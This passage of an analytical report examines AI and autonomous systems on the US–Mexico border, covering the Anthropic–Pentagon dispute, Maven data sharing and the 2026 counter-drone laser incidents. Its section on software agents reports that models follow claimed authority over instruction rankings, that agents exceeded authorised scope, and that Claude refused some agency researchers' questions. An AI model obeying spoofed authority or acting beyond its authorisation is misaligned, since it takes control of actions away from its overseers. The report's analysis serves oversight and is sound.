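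Freezing only the threshold would not be enough, because an update can change the scores the model gives. If a new version scored every shape 0.1 lower, the console would still display a threshold of 0.6, but only shapes that had previously scored 0.7 or more would meet it.

### Separating the provider from the user

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned military command that would provide autonomous systems for other commands to use. According to the Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, it would build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the US military, under a four-star officer. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task.

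The new Autonomous Warfare Command will have its own staff, budget, buying powers and career paths, and will support the existing geographic commands, according to retired Australian general Mick Ryan's outline of a two-page Pentagon memorandum (Ryan, 2026). The Pentagon wants Congress to put the command into law so that it can exist by 1 October 2027. In the meantime, the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems is leading a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt. Each military service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

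Under this plan, the new command would presumably buy the systems and manage their updates, while a regional command would task them and authorise any use of weapons. Parameters such as a detection threshold concern both commands, because the threshold is part of a product that the provider has tested and also determines what the user's soldiers see. On the Mexican border, five organisations could have some claim on the same drone. The new command would buy it, and Northern Command, the regional command, would pass it on to JTF-SB, which might fly it at CBP's request with a crew that one of the services had trained.

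Hegseth's other aims work against this separation. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that he wants to combine buying with operations and bring "decisions and dollars" closer to front-line units. Ryan also sees closer work between the military and industry, on the Ukrainian model, as one of the new command's opportunities, and wants lower-level units to deal with companies in new ways. Units that adapt their own software hold part of the right to update it. That could bring useful changes to the front within days, but two units' drones might soon behave differently, and the provider's test results would not describe either unit's drones. The command does not exist yet, so there is no record to show which aim will take priority.

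Southern Command, the regional command for most of Latin America, has its own autonomous warfare unit. A regional commander with such a unit can control both tasking and settings, and perhaps updates. That commander can change a threshold without asking another headquarters, but has no separate provider to catch a bad change. It is not publicly settled whether the new national command would absorb this kind of unit, supply it or work alongside it.

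### What a supplier keeps after delivery

Companies that supply AI systems can keep some authority over them after delivery. They prepare the updates and may limit permitted uses in the contract. Suppliers of language models also train them to refuse certain requests, which the models can do without anyone at the company being involved at the time.

A lawsuit by Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, produced the most detailed public account of who controls an AI model on US military networks. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplies the model, either to the Department of War or to one of its main contractors. Once the model is running on the Department's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A deployed model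 also does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely, and the Department and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it.

The right to update is therefore split between Anthropic, which decides what the next model will be like, and the Department, which decides whether to accept it. A customer in this position can keep an old version for as long as it works but cannot make a better one itself. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprinted an April order in which appeals judges noted that the Department relies on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude.

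Anthropic's contract terms for the Department allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing these terms. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but it could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the scores, so it might never have known if an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose.

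### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Department AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's argument was mainly about what the technology could safely do. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

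The Department objected to a private company having any veto. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide than about what the military should do. A senior official, Emil Michael, stated that Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. Such a call would be useless to the counter-drone crew with 50 seconds to act. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in the operational chain beyond its usage terms.

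On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from sensitive contracts, or he might invoke a law on essential production to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the Department excluded the company under two laws.

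The two laws led to two cases with opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The court accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

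On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority held that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the Department considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate its version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

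The majority also relied on past conduct. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Both points look weaker in the California record. The health agency where Claude refused questions was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned one military use, possibly the same episode, but Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object.

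As Steptoe explains, the appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The court read the second law as not requiring a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought both laws required one. The rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest.

The best argument for the government is that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The advocacy group America First Policy Institute makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The argument is correct, but it applies to any company that trains a model its customer cannot rebuild. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The risk justifies testing each version and keeping a second supplier ready, but it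 is a much weaker reason to exclude one company and not others.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that "operational control" belongs to the president and the Department, not to a technology company. Nobody had disputed this in the term's military sense, since Anthropic assigned no missions and moved no forces. Its two prohibitions were closer to a caveat, the restriction a country may place on how a coalition uses its troops. The comparison also supports the government's position because, unlike a company, a country that sets a caveat answers to voters for it.

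On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that companies cannot promise safeguards if any safeguard the Department dislikes may lead to exclusion. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample to predict from.

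For now the exclusion applies to the Department of War's contracts, while other agencies may work with Anthropic. DHS, which blocked its staff from using Claude after the president's order, is now allowed to restore access, but JTF-SB is not. If CBP built a software agent on Claude, it could probably use the agent in its own work but could not count on lending it to the soldiers working beside it on the border.

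### Software agents with two sets of instructions

A software agent takes its tasks as text, so anyone whose text reaches it can try to give it an order. Developers therefore train their models to rank instructions by source. The people and organisations whose instructions a model should follow are called its principals.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source in what it calls a chain of command. Rules from OpenAI that nobody else can override rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of the developer who builds a product on the model, those of the user, and finally default guidelines. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, or normally the later one if they rank equally. Text that the model finds in a web page, a file or another program's output has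 no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current form in 2026, names Anthropic, operators and users as principals. Operators are the businesses or agencies that build on the model. Claude generally gives them more trust than users, but the order is not strict, and an operator cannot turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it serves. If an operator gives conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. An operator can also tell Claude which users have authority over which matters. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. The company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so it may not describe a military version.

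Suppose that, in the border scene, the army runs an agent that schedules drone flights, and duty officers from both forces can type instructions into it. The CBP officer tells it to keep the drone at the tower, and two minutes later the army officer tells it to send the drone south. If both count as ordinary users, the later message takes priority under the Model Spec's rule, so whoever typed last controls the drone. Under either document, the agency that sets the agent up could avoid this by stating who decides what, and whoever writes that statement has something very like the right to set parameters.

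It is better for CBP's own agent to send a message to the army's agent than for CBP to have direct access to it. The army's agent should treat the message as information, which an army officer can then turn into a task. This arrangement matches the supporting relationship in military doctrine.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and experiments have found that models fall short of it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *IHEval*, a set of 3,538 test cases across nine tasks, in which instructions in system messages, user messages, earlier conversation and tool output either agree or conflict. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best openly available model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly.

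*Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six models with conflicting instructions about simple formatting. The models did not reliably follow the system message over the user's. Claims of authority, expertise or majority support influenced them more than the ranking of system messages above user messages did. An agent in a headquarters might therefore follow a message that claims to come from a general, despite a rule that the sender has no authority over it.

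Both experiments used models that have since been replaced, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. They also tested conflicts in which one side was supposed to win. The problem is harder when two forces have no common superior below the head of government, because the agent may have no correct ranking to follow.

In several tests in 2026, AI agents also went beyond the scope that people had authorised for them. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the term "insubordination by algorithm" for cases where an AI system exceeds its commander's intent by doing something nobody anticipated. The term only works if there is a single intent to exceed. An agent that borrows a CBP drone to complete an army task may be doing what the army officer wanted while exceeding what CBP agreed to. Until tests show that agents handle such conflicts dependably,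 the two forces would do better to set the limits in the login system. The drone's controls would then reject a flight command from anyone without the right to task it, however the agent had ranked its instructions.

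## How forces under different laws share sensor data

The login system that rejects another force's flight commands can also control who sees the drone's footage. An army and a border agency working in the same area have good reason to share detections, since a soldier's camera may be the only one pointing at the right hillside. But their laws differ on what each may collect about people and whom it may tell. A detection also gains information on its way from the sensor to a patrol, and the law may bar the army from holding some of it.

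### From a moving shape to a patrol

Suppose soldiers of JTF-SB are watching the Arizona desert at night with the G-BOSS(E), an Army surveillance tower, and it detects two people walking north. *CPE-IEW&S Systems Bolster Southern Border Security* (Edwards, 2025) describes the tower as combining video and other sensor data in one display to detect, classify, identify and track what is out there. Soldiers and a Border Patrol agent used one together at Wellton, Arizona, in April 2025.

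| Step | What it adds | Who holds the data | What the holder can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An image or radar return, with time and place | The Army unit | The Army can give it to CBP |
| Classification | The label "person" and a score | The Army unit | The same, though CBP also needs the threshold to make sense of the score |
| Track | A path made from successive detections | The Army unit, or a platform that joins several sensors | The same, as long as the path identifies nobody |
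| Alert | A message asking someone to look | Both forces, once CBP has received it | CBP can act on it and attach records of its own |
| Shared display | Other sensors, police and homeland security records | Northern Command | Depends on each user's access rights |
| Dispatch | An order to a patrol or drone | The force that gives the order | CBP can tell soldiers where its agents are going, but needs a legal basis to share files on the two people |

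The Army can share information with CBP fairly easily. Federal law lets the armed forces give civilian law enforcement any information they collect in normal training or operations that may be relevant to a crime. This fits the rule that soldiers on the border take no direct part in law enforcement, because reporting what a sensor has detected does not normally count as direct participation. Both forces can therefore use the same sensor. The Army's Sentinel radar helps soldiers defend themselves against small drones and also supports the Border Patrol's law enforcement role, according to *US Army enhances border security through interoperability and unique capabilities* (DeWerth-Jaffe, 2025).

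It is harder for CBP to pass information to the Army. The Privacy Act limits what a federal agency may disclose from its files on citizens and permanent residents, although an agency can permit some sharing by announcing it in advance as a "routine use". Long-standing defence department policy also restricts the collection of information about people who have no connection with the department. Both rules can matter as soon as somebody links an unidentified shape on a ridge to a number plate, a face or an earlier arrest, but they matter little before then.

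### Maven on the border

That link is most likely to occur in the shared display. US Northern Command uses the Maven Smart System, a data platform built on software from Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Maven collects data from many sources and uses image models to mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same screen. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

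According to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*, General Gregory Guillot, who leads Northern Command, announced the command's move to Maven in August 2024 and expected to complete it that autumn. He wanted to share live data instantly with other military commands. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems across the military by September 2026.

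On the border, Maven also holds data from outside the military. In an October 2025 interview for Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing*, David Markowitz, the Army's chief data and analytics officer, said that Northern Command's Maven "integrates things the Army could never legally have access to". His examples were law enforcement data and homeland security information. He said Northern Command can have them because of its authorities as a joint command and its relationships with other agencies. He did not name the laws involved.

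The Army contributes data from its Army Vantage platform, which also runs on Palantir software. Vantage holds the Army's most complete information on whether its units are ready, including their personnel, training, equipment and supplies. These data now flow into Northern Command's Maven, so a planner there could in principle see a detection, a related police record, and which nearby Army unit has enough working vehicles to respond. Markowitz did not mention any data flowing from Maven to Vantage. If data did flow that way, something would have to remove the police records before they reached Vantage.

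The legal limit Markowitz described applies to the Army as an institution, so it does not necessarily apply to every soldier. A soldier on Northern Command's staff may be able to open a record that the same soldier would not be allowed to open in an Army office. JTF-SB's troops fall between these two cases because they come from the Army and other services but work for Northern Command. Markowitz did not explain how far down the task force the access extends.

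### Identity checks and access rules

Access rules keep the police records from people who are not allowed to see them. When a soldier opens Maven, the system first verifies the soldier's identity. It can then look up the soldier's organisation, current post and clearance, and compare them with the restrictions on each record. A well-built system repeats this comparison at every request and logs the result. Security engineers call this "zero trust", in contrast to the older practice of checking a password once at login and trusting the user from then on.

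Markowitz said that people who move from Vantage to Maven keep the same identity and the same access to data. This saves them time, but one mistake in the identity system can affect both platforms. JTF-SB's headquarters staff changes often, and each time somebody has to grant or withdraw access for hundreds of people. If an officer's entry isn't updated after a change of post, the officer may still be able to see the old post's records.

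Access rules also have to be built into the software, and at least one Army system lacked many of them. In 2025 an Army technology official reviewed an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield network that Anduril and Palantir worked on, and wrote in a memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army was apparently satisfied, because in June 2026 it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the network's common data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026).

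The memo shows that a platform can merge data for a real division before anyone can control who sees which data. The prototype was not Maven, and the memo is not evidence that Maven had the same faults.

CBP shares its own intelligence more slowly. Its analysts collect search results, notes and photographs in a shared workspace and write a report. Colleagues are supposed to review the report and a supervisor to approve it before other agencies can read it, according to Biometric Update's *CBP intelligence platform sits at intersection of border enforcement and domestic surveillance*. Readers outside CBP also need permission and a demonstrated need to know. The review gives a person the chance to remove a name that another agency has no right to see. A live display that updates every few seconds leaves no time for that review, so the rules for what each agency can see have to be right beforehand.

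In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed restrictive data rules among the problems slowing the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and commands, according to CSIS. That criticism may well be right about sharing between two parts of the military. But some of the same restrictions also apply between an army and a police force, where they exist to keep soldiers out of civilian files, and removing them to save time would defeat that purpose.

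### After a model has merged the sources

Access rules work best on separate records, because the system can show or hide each one. When a model merges records into a new output, such as a score, that output can reveal information the rules were meant to hide.

Suppose a platform scores vehicles near the border from 0 to 1. It adds at most 0.3 for unusual driving and 0.5 for a match with a police file. A soldier who has no right to open the file sees a score of 0.8 on a parked truck. Since driving alone cannot add more than 0.3, the soldier now knows that the police have a file on somebody connected with the truck. The access rule kept the soldier from opening the file, but not from learning the main fact the rule was supposed to protect.

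The platform could give every merged result the strictest restriction of any of its sources. That would keep the file secret, but the truck would disappear from the soldier's screen, or appear with no warning, even if the file described an armed smuggler. With 179 sources, much of the display might be restricted. A better compromise is probably for a CBP officer to release a short warning, such as "approach with care", without the score or the file. This takes the officer's time, but it leaves a record of who decided to tell the soldiers.

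Maven has a tool called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to CSIS, it tracks the rules on what the United States may show to foreign partners, processes requests and automatically sends out material cleared for release, with help from a language model. CSIS describes it only for foreign partners. A version for one country's army and police would need different rules, approved by someone from each force.

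Correcting a shared file also may not correct the copies and results derived from it. If CBP finds that the file on the truck belongs to a different vehicle, it can correct the file in a minute. But the score will change only if the platform recalculates it, and an alert that somebody has already copied into a patrol report will not change. If a developer has used the file to train a model, the model will stay the same until somebody retrains it, even if the file is deleted.

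A lawsuit over a different Palantir system shows how a record entered in one place can lead to a stop in another. In January 2026 an agent from the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) created records on eight people who were observing immigration arrests in Maine. He entered the name and vehicle details of one of them, Carlyn Williams. The government has acknowledged that this entry led to a border stop in March, when Williams and her spouse were returning from Canada, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. ICE is now moving its case records to a new system that will also contain "derived analytical data". The public privacy documents that the outlet reviewed did not explain what happens to such data when the agency corrects or deletes the original record. No military force was involved,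 but a shared military and police platform would raise the same question, and the agency correcting the record might not control that platform.

Merged information also passes from the military to the police. In January 2026, Northern Command set up a counter-cartel task force that combines intelligence from more than 20 partner agencies. According to *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (Guillot, 2026), the task force gives federal law enforcement information based on leads from foreign intelligence operations. A Border Patrol agent who receives such a lead may not know which agency it came from, or whether two reports that seem separate come from the same source.

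### Forecasts from shared detections

Since May 2026, an Army data science team has worked with JTF-SB's analysts on a forecasting model inside Maven. The task force's older reports relied on week-old data, so they showed commanders where people had been crossing rather than where to expect them. According to *Advancing the frontline* (Mills, 2026), the new model is meant to predict where JTF-SB will need mobile radars or quick reaction forces. The team first sorted past detections by sector and station and combined them by state. By June it was looking for outside factors that affect the number of detections. The model was not yet finished, and Mills wrote that recommendations to commanders would come after it was validated.

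The Army team is building the model on a platform that, by Markowitz's account, holds data the Army is not allowed to have. This is not necessarily a breach, because the team can count detections per sector without seeing anyone's name or police file. Mills does not say which parts of Maven the team can access. If the model's outside factors came to include individual police records, the question of a breach would become urgent.

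The accuracy target is also unclear. Mills gives it as "three to five standard deviations at a minimum", but a standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread, not how often a forecast is right. Perhaps the team means that the system should flag only very unusual counts. If daily counts followed a bell curve, chance alone would put about 3 days in 1,000 more than three standard deviations from the average. Border crossings come in bursts, so the real share would probably be higher. The target doesn't measure how often the model would send a radar to the wrong place, and Mills reports no measured error rate.

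A more serious risk is that the model may learn where the sensors are. If 100 people cross each of two stretches of border every week, and the sensors detect 80 on the first and 40 on the second, a model trained on detections will rate the first as twice as busy. If JTF-SB then sends its spare radar to the first stretch and detections there rise to 90, the next forecast will favor that stretch even more, although crossings are still equal. The analysts can correct for this if they record how many hours each sensor was working and sometimes send a radar to a stretch that the model rates as quiet. Mills reports that the team cleans its data weekly and investigates odd results by hand, but does not mention either precaution.

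### When one force's alert launches another's drone

One force currently dispatches help to another only when someone requests it. DVIDS's *Texas National Guard drone teams support border partners, strengthen Guard readiness* (2026) describes a night when Border Patrol agents near Brownsville, Texas, were searching thick brush for two people a homeowner had reported. They were about to give up when their request for help reached a Texas National Guard drone team by radio, through the team's higher headquarters. The team launched within minutes.

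CBP is considering a drone system that could make the radio call unnecessary. On 6 November 2026 it published a request for information from companies about small drones that wait in docking stations. Rahman (2026) reports in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* that an alert from a surveillance tower, a sensor or another system would launch a drone within five minutes, with a goal of three. The drone could find and follow several people or vehicles, send live video to agents, and return to its dock on its own.

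U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is researching the market for drone dock systems and has not decided to buy or deploy any. It may invite companies to demonstrate their drones at their own expense, but a demonstration will not guarantee a contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBP Seeks Drone Dock Systems for Border Patrol* (2026).

The phrase "other systems" could easily cover military sensors. JTF-SB's unmanned boats on the Rio Grande already feed their data directly into systems shared between agencies, according to Hewitt's *Joint Task Force–Southern Border deploys cutting edge tech transforming border operations* (2026). A network of 13 military drone-detection sensors along the border is also part of an interagency sensor architecture, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Enhances Counter-UAS Capability*. If CBP connected its docks to feeds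 like these, an alert from a soldier's sensor could launch a CBP drone without anyone at CBP deciding to launch it. Whoever set the alert threshold on the Army's sensor would then be partly tasking CBP's drones, possibly without any agreement giving them that right.

False alarms would also take up more drone time. In the earlier example of the borrowed drone, the lower threshold produced 58 alerts in a twelve-hour night, 24 of them false. If each flight and recharge took an hour, answering every alert would keep about five drones busy, two of them on false alarms. Those two would be unavailable for CBP's own alerts while they checked the Army's false alarms.

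CBP could avoid much of this by having an agent approve each launch, and there is time for that. A person walking at five kilometres an hour covers about 250 metres in three minutes and 420 metres in five. If an agent spends 30 seconds looking at the image, the walker covers about 40 metres more, a small distance for a drone with a good camera.

The actual number of wasted flights would depend on how often the sensors are wrong. Agents make the final decision about what CBP's autonomous towers have detected. Rahman gives no false-alarm rate for the towers, and Edwards gives none for the Army's G-BOSS(E). The DHS inspector general found technical failures, maintenance problems and an ageing fleet in the Border Patrol's small drone program, according to Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol’s Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says*. These problems could prevent a drone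 from taking off when an alert arrives, but the findings do not measure how often the alerts are right.

Patrols can count false alarms by recording what they find. To measure how many people the tower misses, somebody has to know who crossed, for example by sending staff across a test stretch at night. An inspector who checks only the alert log can find false alarms, such as those caused by deer, but not the people the tower missed.

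### The BSF's own platform

India's Border Security Force is mainly merging data within its own organisation. On 29 September 2025 it opened a command centre that combines feeds from drones, ground sensors and cameras, according to RNA Media's *Drones Buzzing On The Border Front* (2025). The centre's software distinguishes people, animals and vehicles, and alerts duty officers when it detects suspicious movement. A digital map then shows response teams the location's coordinates and the routes to it.

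The sensors, the centre and the response teams all belong to the BSF, so an alert can go from sensor to response team without crossing a legal boundary between forces. The article claims that the system eliminates the risk of delayed alerts, but reports no tests or error rates. The claim is hard to believe of any system that depends on sensors and radio links in fog and marshland.

The BSF also plans what its officials call a "unified AI platform" for the borders with Pakistan and Bangladesh. It would monitor the frontier automatically and predict smuggling hotspots and infiltration routes, according to TelecomLive's *BSF plans AI-powered border surveillance to curb drones and infiltration*, a short notice based on unnamed BSF sources. The plan closely resembles the Smart Border that the home minister announced in May 2026, and may be an early description of it. Its forecasts could have the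 same weakness as the American ones, because the data will not include smugglers whom no sensor detected.

"Unified" seems to refer to the BSF's sensors, not to the forces that might use them. Neither account of the BSF's systems mentions the Army. But on the Line of Control, an Army commander directs BSF troops and would want to see what their sensors detect. The BSF could give the commander a screen in its own centre, send selected alerts, or connect its platform to the Army's. The first two options would let the BSF keep control of its records, while the third would require access rules like those Northern Command needs for Maven.

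## The 2026 laser incidents on the Texas border

Shared sensors are of limited use if neither force knows what the other is flying or where it may shoot. In February 2026, US forces on the Texas border twice fired at objects they had misidentified. The first target was reportedly a party balloon, and the second was a CBP drone.

### El Paso, 6 to 11 February

The Pentagon had lent CBP a high-energy laser, which disables a drone by heating it. According to CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*, the military trained CBP to use it. The weapon had been used overseas, but until recently officials had not considered it for regular use inside the United States.

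The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace, still had safety concerns. On 6 February its top lawyer warned a Pentagon official by email that using the laser without restricting flights created "a grave risk of fatalities or permanent injuries", according to The New York Times' *Inside the Debacle That Led to the Closure of El Paso's Airspace* (2026). *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reported that FAA and Pentagon officials were due to discuss the laser on 20 February. By 10 February, before the planned discussion, CBP agents working alongside military personnel had fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base whose airfield is just north of El Paso International Airport.

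That evening the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso. Controllers in the El Paso tower read the notice at about 9 p.m., two and a half hours before it took effect, according to The New York Times' *The Night the Government Closed the Skies Over El Paso* (2026). The notice was to bar almost all flights below 18,000 feet for ten days, but the FAA lifted it about eight hours after issuing it. By then airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, according to Military Times' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a similar restriction around Santa Teresa, New Mexico, stayed in place after El Paso reopened.

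The FAA probably chose a ten-day closure to cover the rest of the laser trial. An Army official told the local congresswoman that the trial had ten days left. The closure would also have ended on 21 February, the day after the planned meeting.

Accounts differ on whether the laser hit anything. The first reports, such as AP's *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (2026), did not establish whether anyone had fired it. A US official then told NPR that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone that now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). CBS News' sources said the laser had hit at least one balloon. But a later AP report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, states that the shot hit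 nothing.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave a fourth version, in which the FAA and the military had stopped an incursion by cartel drones. He did not say how many drones there were or how they were disabled. The balloon account has the best support, because several outlets reported it from unnamed sources, but no published investigation confirms it.

The agencies also disagreed about who had failed to tell whom. Treene, Liptak and colleagues report in *Communications breakdown over El Paso airspace closure sparks finger pointing* that White House officials blamed the FAA for closing the airspace without alerting them. But the emails seen by The New York Times show that the FAA's lawyer had notified 14 officials, including senior defence officials and White House security staff. El Paso's mayor learned of the closure from his city manager. The Independent's *What to know about the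 counter drone technology* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said communication in the joint task force mission still needed work. A week later, Duffy said he didn't think communication had caused the problem.

### Fort Hancock, 25 or 26 February

About two weeks after the El Paso closure, troops mistook a CBP drone for a threat and shot it down near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* reports that CBP had launched the drone without coordinating with JTF-SB, which was authorised to use counter-drone weapons there.

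In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA described a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. The statement did not mention that the drone belonged to CBP. That information came from unnamed sources and from members of Congress whom officials had notified.

DefenseScoop dates the shoot-down to Wednesday 25 February, but the Associated Press and AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone* date it to Thursday 26 February. The FAA restricted the airspace on Thursday night, the same night that lawmakers received formal notice, so some reports may give the date of the notice instead of the date of the shoot-down. The joint statement did not settle the date or name the weapon, although the Associated Press and AVweb report that it was a laser.

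One of DefenseScoop's sources said the military had coordinated its use of the weapon with the FAA this time. If so, the military destroyed a friendly aircraft even with the coordination that was missing at El Paso.

### What the law requires

Section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, gives the military its power to act against drones inside the United States. Before using this power in a way that might affect aviation safety, the defence secretary must coordinate with the transportation secretary and the head of the FAA. If the transportation secretary reports that the military's methods would harm civil aviation, the defence secretary must consult on how to reduce the harm.

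CBP's power comes from another section of the U.S. Code with the same heading, section 124n of title 6. It requires DHS to coordinate with the FAA in similar circumstances, and to test its equipment and train people on it before using it. An agency or official that knowingly skips the required coordination when using this power can face a civil fine of up to $100,000 per violation or lose the power pending a review. These penalties took effect in mid-January 2026, a few weeks before CBP fired the laser. No fine or suspension over the El Paso incident is publicly known.

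Pentagon officials say the military must coordinate with the FAA before deploying a counter-drone system but does not need its approval, according to a New York Times report relayed by AVweb. The wording of the law supports them, since it uses "coordinate" and "consult" and gives the FAA no veto over a shot. But section 130i also leaves the FAA's authority over airspace intact, so the agency can still close the airspace around a laser it cannot forbid, as it did in El Paso.

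Even the Pentagon interprets the law as requiring coordination before the weapon is used. When CBP fired, the FAA had already sent a written safety warning, and the meeting to discuss the laser was at least ten days away, which suggests that the agencies had not coordinated properly. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees aviation, wrote in a letter that the deployment "likely violated the law" (Senate Commerce Committee (2026)). She also wrote that leaders of the Pentagon, DHS and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies at a classified briefing on 4 March. No court appears to have ruled on whether the deployment was legal.

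The loan made responsibility less clear. The Pentagon owned the laser and permitted its use, while CBP had the authority to fire it, so both had a duty to coordinate with the FAA. Either could have assumed that the other had done so. Public accounts do not show whether they had agreed on who would contact the FAA.

The Fort Hancock incident exposed a different gap. Both laws require coordination with the FAA, but neither requires CBP to tell JTF-SB when it flies a drone. The nearest provision, in section 130i, requires the Pentagon's guidance to give due consideration to identifying or warning a drone's operator before the military disables the drone. It applies only "when practicable", with exceptions such as danger to troops or civilians. A call from the troops to the local CBP office might have satisfied it. Section 130i also sets up a committee for exchanging information about the military's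 counter-drone work. The defence secretary, the attorney general and the head of the FAA run it, and they may invite DHS officials, but the law does not name DHS as a member.

### What the laser does by itself

Reuters identified the laser that CBP fired as LOCUST, a model made by AeroVironment. The Army's version is the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL), which AeroVironment describes as powered by LOCUST. Public accounts describe two automatic functions, tracking and a safety shut-off. The system can lock on to an object and keep the beam on it while the heat damages it.

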